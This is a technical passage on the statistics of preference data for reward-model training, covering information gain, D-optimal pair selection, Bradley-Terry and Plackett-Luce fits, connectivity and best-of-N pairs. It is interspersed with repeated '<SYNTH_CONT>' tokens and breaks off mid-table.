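Fisher information describes how precisely labels measure a quantity near its true value, but it doesn't account for what the learner believed beforehand. To include that belief, one can represent it as a probability distribution over possible gaps and calculate how much the label is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

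Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The expected information gain from a comparison is the entropy of the label as the learner predicts it, minus the average entropy the label would still have if the learner knew the reward gap between the two responses. That remaining entropy is noise from the judge and provides no information about the gap.

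| Learner's belief about the gap | Entropy of the label (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 0.16 |
| +3 or −3, equally likely | 1 | 0.72 |
| +2 or +4, equally likely | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Certainly +3 | 0.28 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the learner gives each response an even chance of winning, so the label has one bit of entropy. If the gap is known to be zero, that whole bit is noise. If the gap is either +3 or −3, the better response wins 95% of the time, so only 0.28 bits are noise and the label removes most of the uncertainty about which response is better. Yet the same pair has low Fisher information, since p(1 − p) is 0.045, less than a fifth of the maximum. Both results hold because a single label can largely settle which response is better while giving little information about the size of the gap.

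The fourth row describes a learner who already knows which response is better and wants to know by how much, which one label barely helps to show. Xing finds the same contrast in the bar experiment, where people's choices carried 0.33 bits about the sign of the gap and 0.0001 bits about its size. Their response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps. He suggests that annotation platforms release the decision times they typically record. This is sensible, though judging the angle of a bar is very different from judging an essay.

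When a label is only weakly informative, the two measures are closely related. Xing shows that as β becomes small, the expected gain is approximately

½ × β²p(1 − p) × (variance of the learner's belief about the gap),

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. The first two factors after the ½ are the Fisher information, and the last describes how much the learner still has to find out. For the belief of +1 or −1 with β = 1, the formula gives 0.18 bits, close to the exact 0.16. For a pair of identical responses the variance is zero, and so is the gain.

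The formula also implies that repeated labels add less and less information. After n labels on pairs of the same kind, the variance of the belief is about 1/(n·β²p(1 − p)), so the next label adds about 1/(2n) nats. Sharpness and gap size cancel, so the hundredth label adds about 0.007 bits and the thousandth about 0.0007, whether the pairs are close or lopsided.

Some pipelines generate corrupted copies and always label them as rejected. The designer can predict every label, so the labels have no entropy for the designer. But if a reward model initially gives a certain kind of corruption a 50% chance of being an improvement, the first label for that kind can carry up to one bit of information. By the thousandth such corruption, the model can predict the label too, so the label carries little information.

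### Choosing pairs by how different they look

If labels differ this much in value, it makes sense to choose pairs before paying to label them. One simple approach is to pick pairs whose responses are very different. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed this as a way to compare preference datasets. They embedded each response with a small general-purpose model and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in each pair, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They counted pairs with a similarity below 0.8 as "high information". By this measure, Anthropic's HH-RLHF contained many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback.

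To test whether the measure predicted anything useful, they trained reward models on high-information pairs and on random samples of the same size. The high-information pairs often gave better accuracy on held-out comparisons for a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. They called the variation surprising and concluded that the value of dissimilar pairs depends on the underlying model.

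The formulas above suggest why the measure is of limited use. Embedding distance roughly approximates the size of d but leaves out p(1 − p), so a superb answer paired with gibberish gets a high rating. It also doesn't account for what the reward model has already learned, so a thousand pairs that differ in the same way can all get high ratings. Finally, the embeddings come from a model with no information about the reward. A copy of the tides answer with one false cause may be almost identical to the original by cosine similarity. The pair would then count as uninformative, even though it isolates the difference a reward model ought to learn.

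### D-optimal selection

D-optimal design, a method from the classical theory of experimental design, avoids all three problems, provided its features are good. It chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of their summed information matrices. A larger determinant means a smaller volume for the ellipsoid of uncertainty around the estimated weights. The determinant is zero if the data leave any direction of the weights undetermined, so the method favours pairs that together cover every direction.

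The effect of one more pair has a simple form. It multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × v,

where v is the variance of the pair's gap under the current uncertainty about the weights. A pair scores well when its outcome is hard to predict and the model is also unsure of the gap. Identical responses have v = 0 and leave the determinant unchanged.

In the example with length and facts, suppose the learner starts with a variance of 1 for each weight, sees ten pairs with d = (1, 1), and now estimates each weight at 0.5. An eleventh such pair would multiply the determinant by 1.08. A pair whose answers differ only in length would multiply it by 1.14. A pair in which one answer is a hundred words longer and the other has one more fact would multiply it by 1.50, because the data so far doesn't show which of the two matters more.

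Shen, Sun and Ton, whose cross-prompt results appeared in the previous section, designed their experiments mainly to test this idea against its rivals. They applied it to the last layer of a small neural network, treating the 64 outputs of the layer below as the features, and used the current model's predictions for p. Their eight selection rules included these:

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
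| Entropy | Predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 |
| Maximum difference | The largest predicted score gaps |
| Design matrix | Large and varied feature differences, regardless of predictions |
| Coreset | A small subset that would give nearly the same fit as all the candidates |
| BatchBALD | A batch with the highest expected information gain, according to a Bayesian model |
| D-optimal | The largest determinant of the batch's information matrix |
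| Past-aware D-optimal | The largest determinant for the batch and all earlier data together |

The first rule, entropy, maximises p(1 − p) without using d, and the third, the design-matrix rule, uses d without p(1 − p). The D-optimal criterion combines the two, so the experiment also tests whether both are needed.

The study used the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from Anthropic's data, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The training set had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. The rules selected 125 to 1,000 pairs per round, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

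The two D-optimal rules did best on both datasets, at ranking a prompt's responses and at picking the best of 500. Their results also varied much less from seed to seed than those of the other rules. Shen, Sun and Ton show the margins as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the labels saved, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the benefit. The two rules kept their lead at every batch size, and doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network changed little.

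Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal rules. One likely reason is that these rules score pairs separately. Finding the best set of 500 among 20,000 candidates is infeasible, so the method scores each pair by how much the determinant of the whole pool depends on it, and takes the highest-scoring pairs. It can therefore select two nearly identical pairs, although the second adds little once the first has a label. Frequent retraining can help the past-aware rule in particular avoid this redundancy.

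In a test with only two features, the D-optimal rule selected varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor point. The entropy rule selected pairs with similar rewards. The maximum difference rule repeatedly compared extreme points with many others, which explored widely but probably produced less informative comparisons.

The main weakness of the evidence is again that a reward model served as the judge. It scores every text in the same way, so the experiments don't test what happens when a person overlooks a subtle error. D-optimal selection with a constant β would overestimate how informative a pair is when its important difference is hard to notice, because the predicted probability looks reasonable and the features differ. Xing argues that choosing better questions can't make up for missing attention, and his lower bounds hold even when a method chooses its questions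 adaptively.

### Choosing the judge, and choosing for a ranking

Liu and colleagues choose the judge as well as the pair. They give each judge a separate sharpness β for each type of question, so a judge can be sharper on music than on economics, and the information from one label becomes β²p(1 − p)d dᵀ. At each step, their algorithm searches all combinations of pair and judge and picks the one that increases the determinant most. They prove that with enough labels the resulting design is D-optimal. It is also at least as good by this criterion as choosing only the pairs or only the judges, as expected, since the joint search includes the narrower ones. They report more accurate rewards than existing methods in simulations and on preference datasets including PRISM, which records who gave each label. The theory assumes that each judge's sharpness is known, but in practice it has to be estimated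 from earlier labels.

The most informative pair also depends on what the labels are for. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) study teachers who rank pupils' work by comparing two pieces at a time. Because the goal is a correct ranking, they propose three rules for choosing the next pair. For each candidate pair, the first rule calculates how much either outcome would change the ranking, the second how much it would reduce uncertainty about each item's place in the ranking, and the third how much it would separate the items' estimated scores. In their simulations, the plain entropy rule still recovered rankings best at low and moderate noise, while the third rule did better at the highest noise levels.

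Entropy's success here is consistent with its weaker results in the language-model experiments. Each piece of schoolwork has its own free score, so the feature difference for any pair is a vector with one +1 and one −1, and all these vectors have the same length. The model cannot represent near-duplicates, and these probably made the entropy rule less effective in the language-model experiments.

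When a rule chooses pairs based on earlier labels, an early mistake may cause it to neglect some comparisons. To prevent this, the convergence proof by Jayasinghe and colleagues requires every pair to keep a positive share of the comparisons. They meet this condition by making some choices at random. That is possible with 20 essays, which form 190 pairs, but not with millions of possible responses, where a model has to rely on its features to generalise.

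Those features are the least certain part of the method. A neural reward model changes them as it trains, so an information matrix calculated before a batch is out of date after it. Shen, Sun and Ton suspect that their last-layer approach works because the language-model embeddings they start from already have a nearly linear relationship with the reward, and they acknowledge that it depends on good embeddings. Liu, Shi and Sun also note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), that researchers haven't fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network.

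## What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from generated pairs

In the calculations so far, a judge compared two responses and the label followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In many synthetic pipelines, one model writes the chosen response, another writes the rejected one, and no judge compares them. Training on such pairs still produces a reward, but it can't be an estimate of a judge's scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what this reward is, starting from the dataset and making no assumption about where its labels came from.

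### The preferences a dataset implies

Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a pair drawn from the dataset has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The conditional preference distribution is

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Among the pairs containing both responses, ω is the share in which y is chosen. The definition applies whether the labels come from humans, a model or a rule. Two long responses are rarely paired with each other more than once, so ω can't be measured by counting and is best thought of as a property of the process that makes the pairs.

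The odds that y beats y′ are P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y). Bradley-Terry fits the dataset if and only if these odds equal h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for some positive function h. In that case, the reward is log h.

### Independent generators

Suppose a pipeline draws the chosen response from a distribution p_plus and, independently, the rejected response from a distribution p_minus, both for the same prompt. The probability of a pair is then the probability of the prompt times p_plus(y | x) times p_minus(y′ | x). In the odds, the probability of the prompt cancels, which leaves

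[p_plus(y | x) · p_minus(y′ | x)] / [p_plus(y′ | x) · p_minus(y | x)].

This has the required form, with h equal to p_plus / p_minus. So the dataset fits Bradley-Terry exactly, and the reward is

r(x, y) = log( p_plus(y | x) / p_minus(y | x) ),

plus the usual free constant for each prompt. Here is an example with three possible answers to the prompt about tides.

| Answer | Probability under p_plus | Probability under p_minus | Ratio | Reward |
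|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and long | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B: correct and short | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

A is chosen over B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of pairs, and B over A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A therefore wins three-quarters of the comparisons between them, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The reward is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two generators assign to a response, whatever the designer meant by "quality". A long answer can score higher than an equally correct short one because the model that wrote the chosen responses tends to write at length. If a large model writes the chosen responses and a small one writes the rejected responses, the reward measures how much more likely the large model is to produce a given text. The large model's favourite phrases and formatting therefore affect the reward, as does its accuracy.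 An excellent answer gets a reward of zero if both models are equally unlikely to write it, while an answer that only the large model ever writes gets an infinite reward.

The same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise. The single-response classifiers that Sun, Shen and Ton tested also have ideal log-odds of log(p_plus / p_minus), so with independent generators they estimate the same reward as Bradley-Terry and are a reasonable substitute for it here.

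Conversely, one can teach a target reward r* by drawing rejected responses from any p_minus that can produce every response, and sampling chosen responses with probability proportional to exp(r*) · p_minus. Every such pair of generators yields the same reward, though some need far more data than others. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that this requires already knowing r*, the reward one wants to learn.

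### The converse is weaker

The theorem has only a partial converse. If a dataset's conditional preference distribution fits Bradley-Terry, then some distribution with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same conditional preference distribution. The proof constructs such a distribution by drawing rejected responses from any base distribution and chosen responses from that base distribution reweighted by exp(r). The responses in the original dataset need not have been independent.

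Suppose a pipeline pairs long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones, and a judge then labels each pair by the Bradley-Terry formula. You can infer from the chosen response whether the rejected one is long or short, so the two responses are dependent, even though every label follows the model.

This limits a diagnostic that Pukdee and colleagues propose. They suggest checking whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, and treating strong dependence as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit. Strong dependence can arise, for instance, when one response is an edited copy of the other, a case covered in a later section. Independence would guarantee a fit, but dependence alone doesn't show whether Bradley-Terry fits, since ordinary judge-labelled pairs can be dependent too.

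### The cycle test

A more direct test uses the odds themselves. Since log-odds add along a chain under Bradley-Terry, they sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons. Equivalently, the odds multiply to one:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) × odds(C over A) = 1.

Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent version of the test for three items. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three results go the other way. *The Network HHD* (2020) calls preferences that pass the test "arbitrage free", by analogy with a currency market where nobody can profit by exchanging currencies in a circle. It shows that these are exactly the preferences that match Bradley-Terry.

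If the probabilities pass the test on every cycle, there are scores that reproduce all of them. We can construct these scores by giving one response a score of zero and every other response the sum of the log-odds along any path of comparisons leading to the first. The choice of path doesn't matter, because if two paths gave different sums, going out along one and back along the other would be a cycle that fails the test.

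Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.8. The odds around the cycle are 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, so no Bradley-Terry model fits. Nothing is circular about these preferences, since A is clearly best and C clearly worst. The trouble is that A should beat C more often than it does. (Preferences that really do run in circles are the subject of a later section.)

If the comparison graph has no cycles, the Bradley-Terry model can't be tested, because it can fit any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 perfectly. Each new comparison adds a score that can be set to match its probability. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for Luce's choice axiom, from which Bradley-Terry follows, and calls a test without cycles "meaningless". A dataset that uses each response in only one pair has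 no cycles, so a perfect fit with free scores on such data is no evidence for the model.

The number of independent checks equals the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus the number of separate pieces in the graph. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten responses to one prompt gives 36 checks. At less than a cent per machine label, labeling each pair twenty times would cost under nine dollars, though the labels would have to vary independently from one call to the next.

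Because of sampling noise, the estimated odds never multiply to exactly one, so we need to know how large a discrepancy is convincing evidence against the model. Makur and Singh (2024) answer this in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* for n items with k comparisons per pair. When every pair is compared, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of items therefore helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels per pair, and a few labels per pair can be enough if there are many items. Their analysis assumes, as is usual, that outcomes don't affect which pairs are compared, so it doesn't cover best-and-worst selection.

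Shared features restore some of the constraints that unconnected pairs lack. If the reward is linear in the features and the feature differences of three unconnected pairs add up to zero, their log-odds must also add up to zero. If they don't, Bradley-Terry could be wrong or the features could leave out something that matters, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine which.

### When the model doesn't fit

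Training still produces a reward when the cycle test fails. Pukdee and colleagues show which one by rewriting the loss as

average loss = constant + Z × average of KL(ω, model's probability),

where Z is the share of pairs whose two responses differ. The average on the right runs over compared pairs, each counted as often as it occurs. KL divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. For a coin with true probability ω and modelled probability q it is

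ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if q = ω. So with enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the dataset's preferences in this sense. If an exact fit exists and the reward model can represent it, that is the one it finds.

In the example where all three win rates are 0.8 and all three pairs are equally common, the closest Bradley-Terry model has a reward gap of 0.97 from A to B and from B to C. It predicts win rates of 0.73 for A–B and B–C, and 0.87 for A–C. If the pipeline produces ten times as many A–C pairs, with the same preferences, both gaps shrink to 0.73 and the predictions become 0.68, 0.68 and 0.81. The mix of pairs affects how quickly the reward model learns whether or not Bradley-Terry fits the preferences, but it affects what the model learns only when Bradley-Terry doesn't fit.

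The fit can also miss a change in preferences altogether. With free scores, it depends on the labels only through each response's number of wins. As Hamilton and colleagues describe, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves each response with the same number of wins, so the fitted scores stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to test their result. They created 16 items, each a random vector with 128 entries, and used them as both prompts and responses. The true reward r* for a prompt and a response was the cosine similarity between a small neural network's outputs for the two. One dataset followed Bradley-Terry exactly. For the other, they shifted probability around randomly chosen three-item cycles, up to 20 per prompt, without changing any response's expected wins, so the closest Bradley-Terry reward was still r*. They trained networks of the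 same design on both datasets, with five random seeds.

| Training pairs | Reward error, BT data | Reward error, non-BT data | Probability error, BT data | Probability error, non-BT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

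The reward error is the root mean squared distance from r*, and the probability error is the average absolute error in predicted win rates, in percentage points. The learned reward gets equally close to r* on both datasets (the difference in the last row is within the noise). But with non-BT data, the predicted win rates are still off by 6.6 points on average after 131,072 pairs, and most of that error would remain no matter how many pairs were added.

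This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show that Bradley-Terry is robust, because the disturbance was chosen so that the fit would still recover r*. There is no reason to expect a real pipeline's departures from the model to cancel in the same way, and when they don't, the fitted reward shifts away from r*.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model fits, a finite dataset leaves some error in the estimated reward gaps between responses. Pukdee and colleagues study how often a fitted reward model orders two test responses correctly. The order is correct if the error in the gap is smaller than the true gap, so accuracy depends on the size of the errors and the size of the true gaps, which they call the margin.

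The errors depend on connectivity, which describes how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. Take two reward functions f and g that the model could represent. Measure how much they disagree about the gaps in the training pairs, and how much they disagree about the gaps in the test pairs. Connectivity is the worst case of the ratio:

λ = smallest value, over all f and g, of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (mean squared disagreement on test pairs).

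If λ is close to zero, two rewards can be nearly identical on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. With a free score for each response, λ is zero whenever the comparison graph is disconnected. With a linear reward, it is zero when the test pairs contain a direction that the training pairs lack. In the earlier example where every longer answer also had more facts, λ would be zero for a test on padded answers.

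With high probability, and for any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ Pr(true gap is at least k) − C / (k²λ).

The first term is the share of test pairs with a true gap of k or more. The second is an upper bound on the share whose estimated gap is off by k or more. C grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as the dataset grows. If C/λ is 0.04 and 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, setting k = 1 guarantees an accuracy of at least 86%.

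This is consistent with the previous section, where large gaps carried little information because p(1 − p) was small. Lower Fisher information means a larger error in the estimated gap, but with a larger margin, it also takes a larger error to reverse the order of the responses. The next table shows both effects for a single pair.

| True gap | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels | Chance that a majority of 5 labels is wrong |
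|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.21 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.23 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.1% |

The estimate is more than twice as uncertain at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.5, but it would have to be off by more than 3 to reverse the order.

The constant C in the accuracy bound also depends on p(1 − p). If every reward lies between −B and B, no gap exceeds 2B, and the proof replaces each pair's p(1 − p) with its value at that largest gap. This value, which is in the denominator of C, is 0.105 for B = 1 but only 0.00005 for B = 5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for rewards on that larger scale. The bound is more useful for showing which factors affect accuracy than for predicting accuracy.

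### Experiments on margin and on negatives

To test the effect of margin, Pukdee and colleagues reused the 16 synthetic items and replaced each prompt's true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This raised the smallest gap between any two responses to 0.125. Reward models trained on the evenly spaced version ranked responses substantially better when pairs were few, and the advantage narrowed as pairs were added. The advantage was largest on the pairs whose original gaps were smallest. All rewards in this experiment lay between −1 and 1, where p(1 − p) never falls below 0.105, so widening the gaps lost little information. The experiment didn't test much larger gaps.

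They then kept the reward fixed and varied the rejected responses, sampling them with probability proportional to exp(α · r*). Negative values of α give "easy negatives" with low rewards, and positive values give "hard negatives" with high ones. For the pairs to teach the same reward, the chosen responses must be sampled with probability proportional to exp((α + 1) · r*).

| α | Typical pair | Estimated connectivity |
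|---|---|---|
| −16 | Both responses among the worst | 0.03 |
| −4 | Both poor | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | Chosen leans good, rejected leans equally bad | 3.97 |
| 0 | Chosen leans good, rejected is random | 3.28 |
| 4 | Both good | 0.49 |
| 16 | Both responses among the best | 0.006 |

These estimates use a slightly different denominator, so only their relative sizes matter. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and accuracy was consistently poor wherever connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, which makes sense because connectivity measures the worst case.

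The failure at both extremes comes from comparing only a narrow slice of the possible responses. The chosen responses had to shift along with the rejected ones, so at α = −16 a very bad response was usually paired with another very bad one. The result is therefore not evidence for or against pairing excellent responses with terrible ones. A pipeline that pairs the best samples with the worst has a different problem, because it also changes the reward that the model learns from the pairs.

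In a further test, the researchers used an algorithm to search for the rejected-response distribution with the highest connectivity, and multiplied the true reward by various factors. The search raised connectivity every time but improved accuracy only when the rewards had been scaled up, because higher connectivity couldn't compensate for tiny reward gaps between responses.

### Four real datasets

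Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Each model was a linear layer on fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested every model on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using new labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
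| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced large margins but had low connectivity to the test pairs, probably because they concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP beat both, with the smallest margin but the highest connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with a large margin and fairly high connectivity.

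The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence about two explanatory factors, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used its own kind of prompt. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet was no less accurate. The absolute values are also odd. Connectivity would be 1 if training and test pairs had the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training pairs score only 0.0009. The measure depends on the worst-covered of thousands of directions in the embedding, and 10,000 pairs are probably too few to estimate that well. Comparing connectivity across datasets may reveal a serious mismatch before training, but I would not trust it to distinguish between two datasets with similar values.

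### Responses that share a beginning

Connectivity takes the responses as given and asks which ones to compare. A pipeline can also change how the responses relate to one another. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, compare two ways of sampling them. In a "chain-based" dataset, the model writes every response to a prompt independently. In a "tree-based" dataset, it writes a beginning, continues it in several ways, and continues each of those in several ways, so that many responses share their opening text. (The tree describes the texts. The comparison graph can still have cycles.)

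Their theory represents a reward model's knowledge as a network of responses. Some links come from labelled comparisons, and others join responses that the pretrained model already treats as similar, so that learning about one also gives information about the other. The reward model estimates the reward gap between two responses by combining evidence along the paths between them. The variance of that estimate is the "inference distance" between the two responses, and a good dataset keeps the average distance small.

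When responses are very diverse, trees do better if similarity is an unreliable guide to reward, and independent responses do better if it is a very reliable one. On less diverse tasks, the two designs have the same growth rates. The advantage of either design is only logarithmic in the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs and a middling value of the theory's diversity parameter (α = 0.5), the formulas give an advantage of about 1.4 times for trees and 2.5 times for independent responses where each does better, ignoring unknown constants.

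Qiu and colleagues tested the designs on conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 pairs per task and GPT-4 as the judge. They trained a language model against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the results. The models trained with tree-based rewards won 74% of comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries, an average of 65%. The tree-based pairs also reduced the average effective length the judge had to read from 301 to 237, because it could skip the shared beginning.

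The gain looks real, but the network theory may not explain it. Two responses with the same opening differ only in what follows, so they are easier for the judge to compare, and the reward model's training data contains fewer irrelevant differences. Either effect could produce better rewards without any change in how information travels between responses. GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, but a separate check against ground-truth labels also showed a gain.

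## Pairs taken from ranked samples

If a judge ranks four explanations of tides from best to worst, the ranking implies a winner for each of the six possible pairs. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36.

These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because some labels in a ranking follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking holds at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits, whereas six separate labels could hold 6. A ranking of nine holds at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 separate labels could hold 36. Six separate labels can come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle, which a ranking can't represent even if the judge's preferences have one.

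Pairs from the same ranking also share errors. In the random-utility reading of Bradley-Terry, a judge perceives each response's score plus some noise. The noise is new in each separate comparison, but in a ranking the judge forms one impression of each response, and that impression affects all K − 1 of its pairs. A judge who overlooks a false cause in one explanation will rank that explanation too high against every other response. If three responses are equally good, a ranking puts A above both others one time in three, while two separate comparisons would both favor A only one time in four.

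*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model trained on human rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass. They attributed this to the correlation between pairs from the same ranking, and noted that each of a prompt's K responses could contribute to K − 1 separate updates. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses. The model now had to process each response only once, and its accuracy and loss on held-out data improved considerably. Grouping the pairs leaves the labels as correlated as before, so the repeated updates on the same text probably caused much of the overfitting.

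Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. Lambert points out that without it, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they yield more pairs. A ranking of nine responses would get six times the weight of a ranking of four. With averaging, both get the same weight, which underweights the longer ranking if it holds more information.

### The Plackett-Luce model

Another option is to treat the whole ranking as one outcome. The Plackett-Luce model, which Fang and colleagues describe as an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items, builds a ranking from the top down. At each stage, the judge picks the next response from those that remain, with probability proportional to its strength exp(r). For four responses,

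P(A, B, C, D) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)).

If the strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of the ranking is 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and its loss is log 8, about 2.08. If a judge names only the best response, the probability includes only the first factor, 4/8.

With two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. Any two responses within a longer Plackett-Luce ranking also follow Bradley-Terry, so splitting a ranking into pairs gives each pair the right probability. But multiplying those probabilities together doesn't give the probability of the ranking. If four responses have the same score, the product is 1/64 for each of the 24 possible rankings, while Plackett-Luce gives each ranking 1/24. The products add up to only 37.5%, and the remaining probability goes to cyclic outcomes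 that can't occur in a ranking.

One can calculate what this mistake costs when the responses have equal scores and the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Separate comparisons with the same Fisher information | Extra variance from fitting pairs instead of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

A ranking of nine is therefore worth about 12 separate comparisons, and counting it as 36 underestimates the variance of the fitted scores by a factor of 3.3. The effect on the scores themselves is much smaller, since fitting the pairs adds at most 14% to their variance here. The table also suggests giving a ranking of nine about three times the weight of a ranking of four, because it holds about three times as much information. Averaging over the pairs in each ranking would weight the two equally, while counting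 every pair equally would give the ranking of nine six times the weight.

Plackett-Luce has a weakness that pairs avoid. It relies on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Fang and colleagues mention the best-known objection, the red bus/blue bus paradox. If a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one shouldn't make them less likely to take the car, but the axiom implies that the probability of taking the car falls from a half to a third.

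Near-copies among sampled responses cause the same trouble. Suppose a judge is equally likely to prefer A or B, and C differs from B by one word, so the judge forms the same impression of both. A then ranks first half the time and last half the time. Splitting these rankings into pairs and fitting those gives all three responses the same score, which is correct. A Plackett-Luce fit to the full rankings puts A about 0.25 below the others, because last place lowers a score by more than first place raises it. If the judge names only the best response, A wins half the time, and the Plackett-Luce fit puts A 0.69 above the others. Samples from one model for one prompt are often near-copies, so splitting the ranking into pairs may be worth the small loss of precision.

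### Choosing only the best and the worst

A full ranking takes effort, and the middle places are often the hardest to decide. Survey researchers sometimes ask only for the best and worst of a set, a format known as best–worst scaling. If A is the best of four responses and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. That settles every pair except B against C, or five of the six. There are 12 possible answers, so each response to the question carries at most 3.6 bits on average, exactly one bit less than the maximum for a full ranking. The share of settled pairs falls as the set grows, to 15 of 36 for nine responses and 125 of 2,016 for 64.

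Best-of-N pipelines usually keep a single pair from each set of responses. The work needed to find that pair depends on the judge. A reward model scores each of the N responses once, and a person may quickly spot the best of a few short answers. A judge who can only compare two responses at a time needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, compare the current winner with each remaining response in turn. Pukdee and colleagues say a knockout tournament takes about log₂(N) comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament of 16 responses has four rounds and 15 comparisons, and finding the worst response as well brings the total to 22. Each comparison produces a labelled pair, and a pipeline that keeps only the final pair discards the rest.

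### The reward that best-of-N pairs teach

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues derive the reward that these pairs teach. They assume that each response has a true score, that no two scores tie, and that the judge always picks the best of N samples. They start with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the N candidates. The previous section showed that independent chosen and rejected responses fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and that a response's reward is the log ratio of its probability of being chosen to its probability of being rejected. It remains to find the probability that a given response is chosen.

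Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N samples scores no higher than y only if all N samples do, which has probability F(y)^N. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^N. Subtracting gives the probability that y itself is the best:

P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The learned reward is therefore log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)), where P_base(y) is the probability of sampling y in a single draw. Since P_base(y) equals F(y) − F⁻(y), the ratio simplifies to

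F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1).

Every term is at least as large for a better response, and the sum is strictly larger, so the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true score.

Suppose the model has four equally likely explanations of tides.

| Response | F | Chance of being chosen, N = 2 | Learned score, N = 2 | Chance of being chosen, N = 4 | Learned score, N = 4 |
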